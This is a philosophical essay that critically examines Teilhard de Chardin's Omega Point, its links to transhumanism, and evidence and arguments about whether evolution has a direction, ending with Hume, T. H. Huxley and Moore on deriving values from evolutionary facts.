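Teilhard began by claiming that matter has an inner side. He reasoned that nothing emerges in evolution unless it already existed in some obscure form, so since consciousness has emerged, every particle must have contained a rudiment of it. He therefore distinguished two kinds of energy: "tangential" energy, which physicists measure, and "radial" energy, which draws matter towards greater complexity and inwardness.

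His premise does not hold as a general rule. Cars produce traffic jams, though no car contains a small one. But one can work out a traffic jam from the positions of the cars, and nobody has worked out an experience from the positions of atoms, so some philosophers still believe that matter has an inner side. Their argument offers no reason to think that this inner side pushes evolution upwards.

According to Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness, the more complex and better organised a structure is, the more conscious it is. He measured complexity by the number and variety of a thing's parts and of the links between them. The human brain is a problem for a simple version of this law. About 69 billion of its 86 billion nerve cells are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, but the few people born without a cerebellum are plainly conscious. Teilhard could answer that the organisation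 of the cells matters more than their number. He would then need a way to recognise the right organisation without first checking which structures are conscious, or the law would be true only by definition.

The third step is a threshold, the arrival of what Teilhard called *reflection*. An animal knows, he wrote, but only a human being knows that he knows. He compared this change to water coming to the boil, when a little more heat turns it to steam, and he traced foresight, planning and freedom of choice to reflection. The threshold now looks less sharp than he supposed. In experiments Robert Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test, and they scored better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, as if they could tell when they had forgotten.

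Teilhard then turned to the shape of the Earth. Other successful animals had spread out and split into separate species. Humans spread over the whole globe but remained one species, because they could talk, trade and learn from one another, and on a closed sphere a growing population has nowhere to go except closer together. World population rose from about 2 billion in 1927 to 8 billion in 2022, or from 13 to 54 people per square kilometre of land. The number of possible pairs among *n* people is

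*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

so four times as many people means about sixteen times as many possible links. Vidal reads this step as an early account of cultural evolution, in which ideas pass sideways between living people as well as down from parents to children.

Crowding brings people into contact, but they can fight as well as unite. Teilhard knew this from carrying stretchers in the trenches of the First World War. Birx (2015) remarks in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* that Teilhard came out of the war more optimistic about humanity's future.

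Teilhard's last step was to argue that if evolution is an ascent towards consciousness, it should culminate in a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point. He thought this must contain whatever is most perfect in our own consciousness, which he took to be personality, and concluded that minds would converge on a centre that is itself personal. However, a rising series need not have a highest member, as the whole numbers show, and a series that does stop may have met an obstacle. Some trees have evolved to be more than a hundred metres tall, but this does not show that they were evolving towards a supreme tree.

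### Steered or merely joined?

Teilhard wanted people to direct much of evolution deliberately. He expected the discovery of genes to give them control over heredity, and hoped they would create new kinds of organism. He welcomed computers because they relieved the brain of tedious work and sped up research, and he described the world's machines and broadcasting networks as a kind of "super-Brain". He called for "a nobly human form of eugenics" to replace natural selection. He wrote this between 1938 and 1940, while Germany was enforcing its sterilisation law, and did not say who would set the standard. That omission matters a good deal because, in letters to which the theologian John Slattery has drawn attention, Teilhard doubted that the Chinese had the same human value as white people.

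These proposals make Teilhard sound like an advocate of intentional evolution, but he also believed that Omega already exists and draws minds towards itself through love. In the 1947 essay he wrote that thinking beings are "under an irresistible compulsion" to communicate and finally to unite. He listed plagues, war, sterility and the cooling of the universe as ways humanity might end early, but said past evolution made him sure that none of them would end it.

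The past does not justify that much confidence. Any species able to look back on its history will find that it has survived so far, whatever the odds were, and almost every species that ever lived has died out. Teilhard's certainty also narrows the purpose of human effort. Intentional evolution requires people to foresee an outcome, aim at it and be able to correct it. Teilhard's humanity can foresee and aim, but it cannot change the destination and has no need to guard against failure, so it can choose only how fast to get there and by what means.

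He did leave people one other choice. Minds unite in Omega by love, and nobody can compel love. A Catholic reviewer, in *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin*, explains that for him evolution reaches its final term only when the whole human race acknowledges Christ in unison. But if people are free to refuse, what makes the ending certain? A defender might appeal to large numbers, since insurers can predict how many of their customers will die without knowing which. Large numbers make averages predictable, though, and they make unanimity less likely. Suppose that each of 8 billion people independently has one chance in a billion of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is then

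(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ e⁻⁸,

or about one in 3,000. Near the end of *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard himself allowed that humanity might divide, with one part accepting Omega and the other rejecting it. This protects freedom at the cost of the single convergence that he had argued for.

In Teilhard's account, people therefore mostly join the process rather than direct it. This is acceptable in a religion, since Christians do not expect to choose what salvation consists of. But it means his account gives only weak support to the claim that humans can direct the evolution of intelligence, because his confidence in the result comes from a nonhuman power.

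### "Union differentiates"

Teilhard insisted that people would not dissolve in Omega. His principle was that "union differentiates", meaning that the members of a body, a society or a union of spirits become more distinct from one another as they join.

"Differentiates" can mean here that the members of a group come to do different jobs, or that each becomes more fully a person. Teilhard needed the second meaning, but the cells of a body illustrate only the first. A red blood cell, for example, loses its nucleus as it matures, and with it the ability to divide. This makes it very different from other cells, but it is suited to only one job.

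A beehive has the same defect. It is highly differentiated, with workers that nurse, build, guard and forage, but those workers also rarely reproduce, destroy most of the eggs that other workers lay, and usually die if they sting a mammal. Teilhard's answer was that a hive is a single enlarged family whose members lack reflection, whereas humans unite as thinking individuals from many families. This is a fair answer about bees, but it is less reassuring about a hive mind made of human brains, which is closer to what he meant when he wrote of the Earth becoming "a single vast grain of thought".

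The two halves of an ordinary brain communicate through some 200 million nerve fibres. They specialise, with language mostly on the left in most people, but they normally amount to one person. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads, have a thinner connection between their brains, formed by a bridge of tissue. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. The twins still have separate personalities, and they disagree with each other. Some unions of minds therefore preserve separate persons and others may not, and Teilhard did not say how close a union can be before it stops preserving them.

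Teilhard saw that the mass movements of his day had produced something like an anthill instead of brotherhood, but he also wondered whether totalitarianism was "the distortion of something magnificent". He thought it went wrong by forcing people together from outside and treating them as interchangeable, whereas love joins them person to person. The totalitarian state clearly fails this standard, but its rulers also speak of love and brotherhood, so a citizen needs signs that are harder to fake, such as whether people may disagree in public, keep secrets and leave.

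Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on human dignity and artificial intelligence, draws a similar contrast from two biblical stories. The builders of Babel had a single language, technology and direction, and chose "homogenization over communion". Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section and listening to their concerns. The listening is the important difference, since a dictator can also divide up the work, and Teilhard's "unanimous" final state has no obvious place for it. If nobody in Omega ever disagrees, an outsider could not tell whether the members had been persuaded or absorbed.

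### Medawar, the Holy Office and Teilhard's defenders

*The Phenomenon of Man* sold extremely well in France from 1955. Bernard Towers reports in *Teilhard de Chardin* that a *Sunday Times* contributor thought the English translation might be the book of the century. The biologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize, thought most of it was nonsense. His 1961 review in *Mind*, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, is among the most hostile by any well-known scientist.

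Medawar mainly accuses Teilhard of cheating with words. Teilhard asked people to read the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", yet he used "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics. He claimed that complexity rises in geometrical progression, though he had no single quantity to multiply. He also described the first cells as infinitely complex, which Medawar objects would leave little room for complexity to increase. Medawar suggests that the sound idea behind radial energy is information, since a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. But information is not consciousness, and he denies that scientific evidence supports a main line of evolution leading to humans. He considers Teilhard's account of how individuals survive within Omega merely an evasive trick.

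The review is unfair in places. Medawar belittles Teilhard's scientific career, although Birx credits him with major work on the geology of the site near Peking where his colleagues found fossils of *Homo erectus*. But Medawar's criticism of how Teilhard uses words is serious, and it does not depend on his view of that career. Radial energy can push things towards Omega only if it is a physical force rather than a metaphor, and instruments ought to detect such a force.

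Teilhard's admirers included distinguished scientists besides Julian Huxley, who introduced the book in English. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, called him one of the great thinkers of the age in his 1973 essay *Nothing in Biology Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution*. The Anglican theologian Charles Raven defended him in a 1962 book. *Teilhard de Chardin, Scientist and Seer*, a review of that book, says that Raven treated most of the critics gently but took deep offence at Medawar. Vidal offers a more useful defence by separating what can be repaired from what cannot. He discards orthogenesis, the belief in a built-in drive towards perfection that Teilhard shared, but keeps the idea that humanity is forming a new level of organisation, as single cells did when they formed bodies. This defence is reasonable, although the revised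 theory no longer predicts Omega.

The Church also objected. In the 1920s Teilhard's Jesuit superiors forbade him to teach or publish his theology after an essay on original sin reached them. The Holy Office's *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ* (1962) warned that his books abounded in "ambiguities and indeed even serious errors" against Catholic doctrine, and urged bishops and seminary heads to protect young people from them. It expressly left the science aside and did not list the errors. In 1981 the Vatican denied press reports that it had changed its mind. The Carmelite Library's *FOUND Warning against Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* (2017), a note prompted by a library member's discovery of the 1962 warning inside a book, says the warning reads curiously now that Pope Benedict XVI has praised Teilhard's vision.

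Medawar and the Holy Office agreed on little else, but both accused Teilhard of ambiguity. So did the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, a much more sympathetic reader. In a 1960 review, excerpted in *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he complained that people with opposite views of human origins could read Teilhard's book with equal enthusiasm. That may help explain its sales. It also makes the range of Teilhard's admirers weak evidence for his conclusions, because they may have been agreeing with different claims.

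### A forerunner of transhumanism?

The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues that Teilhard was among the first to set out transhumanist themes, including genetic engineering, thinking machines and accelerating technical progress that leads to superhuman intelligence. He also traces Teilhard's influence through the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who turned Omega into a computer at the end of time, to Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Steinhart's motive is partly political, since he thinks that conservative Christians could stop transhumanism in the West and that Teilhard might help its supporters find Christian allies.

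Steinhart modernises Teilhard by replacing consciousness with computation. He calls one computer more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but not vice versa. This avoids having to treat atoms as conscious, but any two general-purpose computers can simulate each other, given enough memory and time, so neither is more powerful by this definition. The ascent in power would stop at the first such machine. Steinhart continues it by imagining infinitely powerful computers at every point of space, but no known physical process would produce them.

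Steinhart also connects these computers to Fedorov's problem of resurrecting the dead. He suggests that an advanced civilisation would have a duty to resurrect them, and could do so without surviving records by running every possible mind as a program. But these minds would include countless people who never lived, with nothing to distinguish them from those who did.

Teilhard's methods make a strong case for calling him a forerunner of transhumanism, but his goals weaken it. He wanted most of the tools that transhumanists want, and for the same immediate purpose of extending human powers. But he regarded the spread of intelligence through space as a dead end, and Steinhart reports that he expected a final passage out of matter, which he identified with the return of Christ. Teilhard wrote that this event needs both "Heaven" and a humanity that has reached maturity. On this view, human work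 is necessary but not sufficient, whereas most transhumanists have nothing else to rely on.

Recent Catholic teaching raises the same issue. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) describes transhumanism as a naive and arrogant pursuit of immortality within this world. It criticises the dream of an "evolutionary leap" by which people would create themselves, and says that no "substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tension between human limits and the desire for the infinite. *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026) reports that the document also warns that people who put total trust in a world run by machines would exchange the living God for a "virtual God". This charge applies more to Barrow and Tipler's computer than to Teilhard's Omega, which exists before any machine and does not depend on one.

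Teilhard's eugenics is harder to reconcile with this teaching. Leo XIV asks Christians to accept human weakness and limits "without considering them an error to be corrected". Someone can accept that and still treat a disease, but can hardly support a programme to decide which kinds of people should be born. Teilhard thought that humanity had to take charge of its heredity to be ready for God. The Commission replies that being human is a gift from the start, so nobody has to be bred to a required standard to receive it.

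## Whether evolution has a direction

Three and a half billion years ago the Earth had only microbes. It now has microbes, redwoods, ant colonies and people, so some living things have plainly become far more complex. The trajectory claim goes further than this, and how much further depends on what its supporters mean by a direction. They could mean any of three things:

- *a rising maximum*: the most complex organism alive becomes more complex as time passes;
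- *a rising average*: the mean complexity of all species goes up;
- *a selected tendency*: natural selection makes lineages, or lines of ancestors and descendants, more likely to gain complexity than to lose it.

The maximum and the average can both rise in evolution while most lineages show no increase. Similarly, if one villager wins the lottery, the village's largest fortune and its average fortune both rise, but the other villagers are no richer and have no reason to expect to be. Only a tendency driven by selection would help anyone forecast what comes next, and Stewart needs a forecast because he wants people to use evolution's trajectory to guide their actions.

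Comparing a group's first members with its last survivors is a poor way to find an evolutionary tendency. Fossils now show that horses, long a textbook case of steady increase in body size, stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms for about 35 million years. The family then branched out, and some branches grew larger while others stayed the same size or shrank. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, the comparison would not have suggested a law of increasing size.

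### How a manager makes cooperation pay

Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that selection favours cooperation on ever larger scales. Self-reproducing molecules joined to form simple cells, and simple cells joined to form eukaryotic cells, the larger kind that make up animals and plants. Those cells formed bodies, and some animals formed societies. Human culture continued the series with bands, tribes, kingdoms and nation states. Stewart does not think that selection favours complexity as such, and he accepts that it often favours simpler organisms.

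The main obstacle is free riding. Suppose ten cells live together, and each can do work that uses 3 units of its energy and yields 10, shared equally among the group. If all ten work, each receives 10 units, for a net gain of 7. But a cell gets back only 1 unit from its own work, so it is 2 units better off idling whatever the others do, and if every cell idles, they all get nothing.

If a manager takes 3 units from any idler, idling saves 2 units but loses 3, so members do better by working. The manager can keep 1 unit from each worker and still leave them with 6. Stewart uses "management" for anything with the power to reward cooperators and suppress free riders. His examples include RNA molecules that controlled the chemistry of the earliest cells, companies that dismiss idle staff, and governments that punish theft. Management can also exist within the members themselves. In an insect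 colony, it consists of inherited dispositions that all the members share, such as worker bees' habit of destroying one another's eggs.

A manager could also take 6 units from each worker and leave them with 1, which is still better than nothing. Stewart answers that groups compete, so a group with a greedy manager will tend to lose to groups whose managers take less. This is reasonable where there are many groups, but it fails for the step he cares about most, a single organisation covering the whole planet, because there can be only one of those at a time. Stewart admits this and concludes that people will have to build it on purpose. Whether they should is a question about value, but the admission also matters for the trajectory claim, because it means that selection on Earth will not produce the next step in the series. He expects competition to resume between planets, though no other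 inhabited planet is known.

### The major transitions

Stewart's series resembles the one in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Mills, Macalady and colleagues explain in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information. The two biologists also noticed that things that could reproduce alone before a transition could reproduce only as parts of a larger unit after it. For example, the ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now multiply only inside cells.

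The last transition on their list of eight was from primate societies to human ones, with language. Later biologists objected that this one doesn't fit, because humans did not merge into a larger individual. The objection also applies to Stewart (2020), whose *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* counts modern societies, alongside bodies and complex cells, among the wholes that "evolve and adapt". Citizens can emigrate, have children abroad and overthrow the government, whereas a liver cell cannot leave the body and found its own lineage. Nations also break up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, mostly because empires dissolved. Stewart is right about the long run, since the number of independent political units has fallen a great deal over several thousand years. But that trend can reverse for most of a century, so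 past consolidation is not enough to show that it will continue.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not draw his conclusion. In a *Nature* article that year, they wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time and no evidence that they generally do. The transitions they listed also lead in many directions. Later versions of the list include naked mole-rat colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of specialised animals, and neither has anything to do with the origin of human intelligence.

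Stewart agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people should trust a trend only if they can identify its causes and test them. His account offers causes, but the tests are weaker. He predicts that life on other planets consists of cooperatives nested inside one another, which nobody can currently check. He also predicts that the dangers of war and climate change will push nations towards global government, but adds that these dangers may destroy civilisation first, so it is hard to say which outcome would prove him wrong.

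### Chaisson's energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson looked for a direction on a larger scale, with a measure that applies to stars as well as to animals. In *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) he divided the power flowing through a system by its mass and called the result *energy rate density*. He gave it in ergs per second per gram, 10,000 of which equal one watt per kilogram.

| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
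|---|---:|---:|
| Galaxy (Milky Way) | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Star (Sun) | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Planet (Earth) | 75 | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animal (human body) | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Modern society | 500,000 | 50 |

The list is in rough order of first appearance, and the values rise a millionfold. A person gives off more power per kilogram than the Sun because most of the Sun's mass produces no energy at any given moment.

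However, energy rate density does not measure what the energy is used for. A computer may have the same energy rate density whether it is proving a theorem or repeating a pointless loop. A mouse uses several times as much energy per kilogram as a person, and a hovering hummingbird uses about 200 watts per kilogram, four times the figure for modern society. A 1.5-kilogram toaster drawing 800 watts uses over 500 watts per kilogram.

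The value for society also depends on a choice about mass. Chaisson divides the world's power consumption, about 18 trillion watts, by the weight of human bodies alone. But most of that power goes through engines, furnaces and buildings. Manufactured things weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, according to the estimate by Elhacham and colleagues that supported Vernadsky. Dividing by that mass instead gives

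18 × 10¹² watts / 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms ≈ 0.016 watts per kilogram,

which puts modern society below plants. And even if every value were beyond dispute, the table would show only a rising maximum, because it picks out the newest kind of system at each stage and ignores the stars and microbes that carried on as before.

### Gould's random walk

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the maximum complexity of life can rise even if complexity brings no advantage. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, near a lower limit he called the "left wall". Lineages could hardly become simpler from there, so as they spread out, some became more complex. Gould thought people mistake this spread for progress.

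A simple model shows how strong the effect is. Start many lineages at a complexity of zero and toss a coin for each at every step. Heads moves the lineage up by one and tails moves it down by one, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. Without the floor, the lineages would spread equally in both directions and their average would stay at zero. The floor folds the lower half of the spread onto the upper half, so after *n* steps the average is about

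√(2*n* / π).

The average complexity in the model is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000, although complexity brings no advantage at any point in the model. With a million lineages, the most complex would reach nearly 500 by the end, and anyone who studied only that lineage would see a large rise in complexity. About one lineage in eleven would still be at 10 or below.

If each lineage away from the floor in this model had a 51 per cent chance of moving up at each step, the average after 100 steps would be about 9, hardly different from the 8 expected without that advantage. After 10,000 steps it would be about 225 instead of 80. Even a weak selected tendency should therefore have a large effect over a long history, but recognising it would require knowing the number and size of the steps, and nobody knows either for the history of life.

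Gould's argument shows that the rise alone is no evidence of a selected tendency, and it moves the burden of proof to those who claim one, but it doesn't prove that selection had no effect. He added that bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years and still dominate life by numbers. Stewart replies that some bacteria did join larger wholes, as mitochondria, and that others live where a larger organism would not fit, such as the gaps between soil particles. He adds that humans are now bringing more and more of the rest under their management. The soil example explains well why some bacteria remain single, but it implies that integration has no advantage in their surroundings. That leaves a tendency that holds only in some habitats, which is much less than a direction for life as a whole. In an abstract that appears in *Does Evolution Have a Direction?* (2014), Stewart also names diversification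 as a second great trend besides integration, and diversification is very close to Gould's spread.

### McShea's tests

The biologist Daniel McShea turned this dispute into a measurable question. He calls a trend *driven* if most lineages tend to move the same way, and *passive* if they move in different directions and the overall pattern comes from something like Gould's wall. He and others have developed three main ways to tell driven trends from passive ones.

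The simplest test of whether a trend towards complexity is driven or passive is to check whether the minimum complexity rises. In the simulations that *Evolutionary Trends* uses to illustrate this test, the simplest species become more complex along with the rest when the trend is driven, but stay near the lower limit when it is passive. The trend across life as a whole looks passive by this test, because bacteria still exist. But the test is not conclusive, since selection might favour complexity only in lineages that have already moved away from the lower limit.

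Another way to test whether a trend is passive or driven is to examine a smaller group far from the lower limit. If the trend is passive, the limit cannot affect this group, so its members should spread evenly in both directions. If the trend is driven, the group should skew upwards, as the whole does.

The most direct test is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count the changes in each direction. Discover Magazine's *Onward and Upward?* describes how McShea did this for backbones. He measured six dimensions of each vertebra and treated a backbone as more complex the more its vertebrae differed. He then compared animals about 30 million years apart in five groups (squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins) and found no trend in complexity.

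But the complexity of backbones is only one kind of complexity. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, distinguishes the number of different parts, the number of different interactions between them, and the number of levels at which parts are nested inside wholes. An animal can score high on one and low on another, so he doubts there is an answer to whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite. For animals in general, he found good evidence of a rise in only one kind of complexity, and only early in their history of more than half a billion years.

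Nesting is the kind of complexity that matters to Stewart, and its maximum has certainly risen. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life*, found that two jumps in complexity account for most of the growth in the size of organisms. There have been too few major transitions to test statistically whether lineages are biased towards such jumps, so Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, used family trees from many branches of life to trace smaller changes in how far a colony or other group had become an individual in its own right. In most of their analyses, they could not reject equal rates of increase and decrease, and several groups showed a bias towards decrease. Some sweat bees, for instance, have gone back from colonies to solitary life more than once.

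This is the most direct evidence against Stewart, but it isn't decisive, because a failure to find a bias may mean that the sample was too small. With 20 independent changes, a standard test would detect a true ratio of 60 increases to 40 decreases only about one time in eight. A modest tendency could therefore have gone undetected, but the powerful one that Stewart's extrapolation requires should have been easier to see.

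Driven trends do exist in some groups. A study of crustaceans, which measured complexity by the variety of jobs their limbs do, found one lasting half a billion years. The evidence from mammals is mixed. A study of their backbones found both driven and passive aspects, its researchers wrote in Rationale Magazine, with only some lineages raising the upper limit of complexity. *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* describes separate research on fossils, which found that complexity increased in distinct steps linked to more active ways of life, and easily ruled out a gradual and steady increase.

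A driven trend need not come from selection either. When a body has many copies of a part, such as vertebrae, random mutations can make the copies differ even if the difference is useless. The parts of an organism can also become simpler as the whole becomes more complex. In *Three Trends in the History of Life*, McShea (2016) describes a loss of differentiation at the lowest levels of organisms, which he calls a "complexity drain". The red blood cell, which has no nucleus, is an extreme case.

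### Convergence and contingency

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris defends a different kind of direction. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he argues that evolution repeatedly produces similar solutions, so that something like humans was more or less bound to appear once complex life was under way. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times. Crows and octopuses both use tools, although their last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm. Gould argued the opposite in *Wonderful Life* (1989), writing that if the history of life were replayed from an early point, it would come out differently each time and would almost certainly not include humans.

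Experiments with bacteria can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*, and samples of them have been frozen at intervals. All twelve became better at growing on the sugar they were fed, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. When his colleagues restarted that population from the frozen samples, only those from about generation 20,000 onwards evolved the ability again, apparently because earlier ones lacked a necessary mutation. This seems to support the role of contingency, but in 2016 another team used conditions that rewarded the change more directly and obtained it many times within about a hundred generations. An event that happens once in a long experiment may be rare because it is difficult or because the conditions did not favour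 it.

Convergence is good evidence that certain problems have a limited number of solutions, but weaker evidence that evolution has a direction, for two reasons. First, animals also converge on losses. Many kinds of cave fish have independently gone blind, because eyes waste energy in the dark. Second, nearly all the 40 kinds of eye belong to animals, which share an ancestor that already had much of the necessary equipment. The repeated evolution of eyes after that point doesn't show how likely animals were to evolve in the first place. Similarly, the intelligence of crows suggests that many animals could evolve some form of intelligence, but only one lineage is known to have built a technological civilisation.

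### Why observers cannot argue from their own existence

Suppose two universes each have a trillion habitable planets. In one, intelligent beings evolve on half the planets. In the other, they evolve on only one in a billion, which is still a thousand planets. Every intelligent being in either universe will find that evolution on its own planet led to intelligence, so none can use that observation to work out which universe it lives in. Some philosophers reply that one's own existence favours theories on which more observers exist. Even if they are right, one's existence would favour a universe with more planets just as much as one where evolution tends towards intelligence.

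The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that the timing of our appearance might still be informative. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so the two periods could have differed by a factor of a thousand. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. If it normally took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence. But if it normally takes far longer, it never evolves on almost all planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear well into the time available. Carter concluded that intelligence is very rare.

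He blamed a small number of *hard steps*, meaning necessary changes that would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. Let *T* be the habitable period. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time at which the last of *n* hard steps occurs, on the planets that complete them all, as

*nT* / (*n* + 1).

Suppose *T* is 5 billion years and the two steps required would take 50 billion and 500 billion years on average. Only about one planet in 2,000 completes both in time. On those planets, the steps occur on average after about 1.7 and 3.3 billion years, even though one is ten times harder than the other, because if either had taken much longer, time would usually have run out. Evenly spaced steps can therefore look like steady progress even when each step was unlikely.

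If *T* is 10 billion years, a model with one hard step predicts that humans appear after 5 billion, close to the real figure. Later climate models reduced the estimate of the Earth's habitable period to between 5 and 6 billion years, which means humans arrived about 80 per cent of the way through. That fits four steps. Watson adds that some steps took effect slowly. Oxygen-releasing microbes, for example, appeared perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. Allowing 1.5 billion years for such delays lowers the best estimate to between two and three steps. His candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and the human combination of abilities.

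Mills and colleagues dispute the assumption that evolution and the Earth's environment change on independent timescales. People cannot live permanently in air with much less than 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Humans may therefore have appeared late because the planet could not support them earlier. On this account, there may be no hard steps.

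They also argue that an event that happened only once need not have been improbable. Other cases may have died out and left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic machinery from bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, but it has only three known photosynthetic species. If these had died out early, biologists would probably never have known about them. The first success may also have prevented a second by taking over the available habitats or changing the environment. Oxygen, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life could begin.

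Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and Watson still defends hard steps. Part of the disagreement is about photosynthesis, because oxygen could make animals possible only after some microbe had evolved the ability to produce it. Astronomers may be able to help by looking for oxygen on other planets. If there are no hard steps, planets with oxygen-rich air should be common wherever life has had long enough to develop, but they should be very rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step. Oxygen found together with methane would be the most convincing sign of life, since non-living processes can also release oxygen.

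If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence is more likely to evolve than Carter thought, but it doesn't follow that selection drives lineages toward it. In their model, environmental changes remove obstacles, which explains when intelligence could evolve but not why lineages would evolve toward it once the obstacles were gone.

### What survives of the trajectory claim

The claim that maximum complexity has risen holds up, and for nested levels of organisation the rise is about as well established as any trend in the history of life. Whether average complexity has risen depends on what one counts. If every organism counts equally, the average is still close to that of a microbe. There is evidence that selection favours greater complexity in some groups, such as crustaceans, but no such evidence for life as a whole. Stewart's management theory plausibly explains how large cooperatives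 hold together, but it does not imply that even larger ones will follow.

A trend toward intelligence has the weakest support, because none of these tests measured intelligence. A more varied backbone does not make an animal think, although Teilhard's law was supposed to connect complexity with consciousness. McShea pointed out in 1994 that if the trend in primates were passive, the most intelligent species would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. Likewise, a lineage that has reached 80 in the random walk will on average still be at 80 a hundred steps later. People may still be able to make future minds more intelligent than present ones, but they should not expect natural selection to do so.

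## Whether a direction in evolution gives a reason to continue it

Suppose the evidence for a trend towards intelligence were much better than it is, and biologists agreed that selection drives it. Anyone who wanted to act on this would have to reason roughly as follows:

1. Evolution tends towards greater intelligence.
2. People ought to promote whatever evolution tends towards.
3. Therefore, people ought to promote greater intelligence.

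Advocates tend to state the first premise and the conclusion but omit the premise between them. The conclusion does not follow without it because, as David Hume observed in 1740, statements about what is do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be.

The missing premise, that a direction in evolution gives us a reason to continue it, is hard to believe when stated. Tumours evolve by natural selection. Cancer cells that survive a drug leave more descendants, so a tumour under treatment tends to become resistant. An oncologist who understands this trend has a reason to fight it and no reason to help it along. A defender could limit the premise to trends in life as a whole, but would then have to explain why a large process deserves support when a small one of the same kind does not.

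### T. H. Huxley's lecture

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, attacked the premise in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in May 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" was misleading, because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that the moral progress of society depends on combating the struggle for existence.

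*The Spectator* replied later that month that evolution produces moral laws just as much as it shapes a falcon's beak. Huxley had already granted this. The moral law and the urge to steal both evolved, so their origin cannot show that people should obey the first and resist the second.

The philosopher John Dewey, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), argued that Huxley had not really set morality against evolution. In Dewey's view, a gardener who pulls up weeds uses one part of nature to change another, rather than fighting nature as a whole. This is a better description of what people do, but it gives the gardener no basis for deciding which plants to keep. Huxley himself rejected evolution as a guide but had a modest hope of directing it. People had turned a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog, and he hoped that the same intelligence could do something about the savage instincts of human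 beings.

### Moore's objection and Julian Huxley's answer

One way to avoid needing the missing premise is to define "good" so that whatever is more evolved is better. The philosopher G. E. Moore considered this in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was discussing the view that evolution, by showing the direction in which we are developing, "thereby and for that reason" shows the direction in which we ought to develop. His main example was Herbert Spencer, who held that ethics studies the form that conduct takes in the last stages of its evolution.

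Moore thought goodness was "simple, unanalysable, indefinable". His best-known argument is that the question "This is more evolved, but is it good?" always makes sense. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

Moore's argument shows at most that "good" and "more evolved" differ in meaning, and two terms that differ in meaning can still refer to the same thing. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because the structure of H₂O explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. To be the same thing as goodness, being more evolved would have to explain why kindness is good and cruelty is bad. It does not, because kindness and cruelty are both products of evolution.

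Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere recommended an entirely different view, that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. This view avoids defining good by evolution, but it gives us reason to continue an evolutionary trend only while the trend makes creatures happier.

Moore called the mistake the "naturalistic fallacy", and writers have since applied the name to Hume's point as well. Teehan and diCarlo (2004), in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, use the term to mean deriving values from facts, and report that critics often invoke it to limit the claims made in evolutionary ethics.

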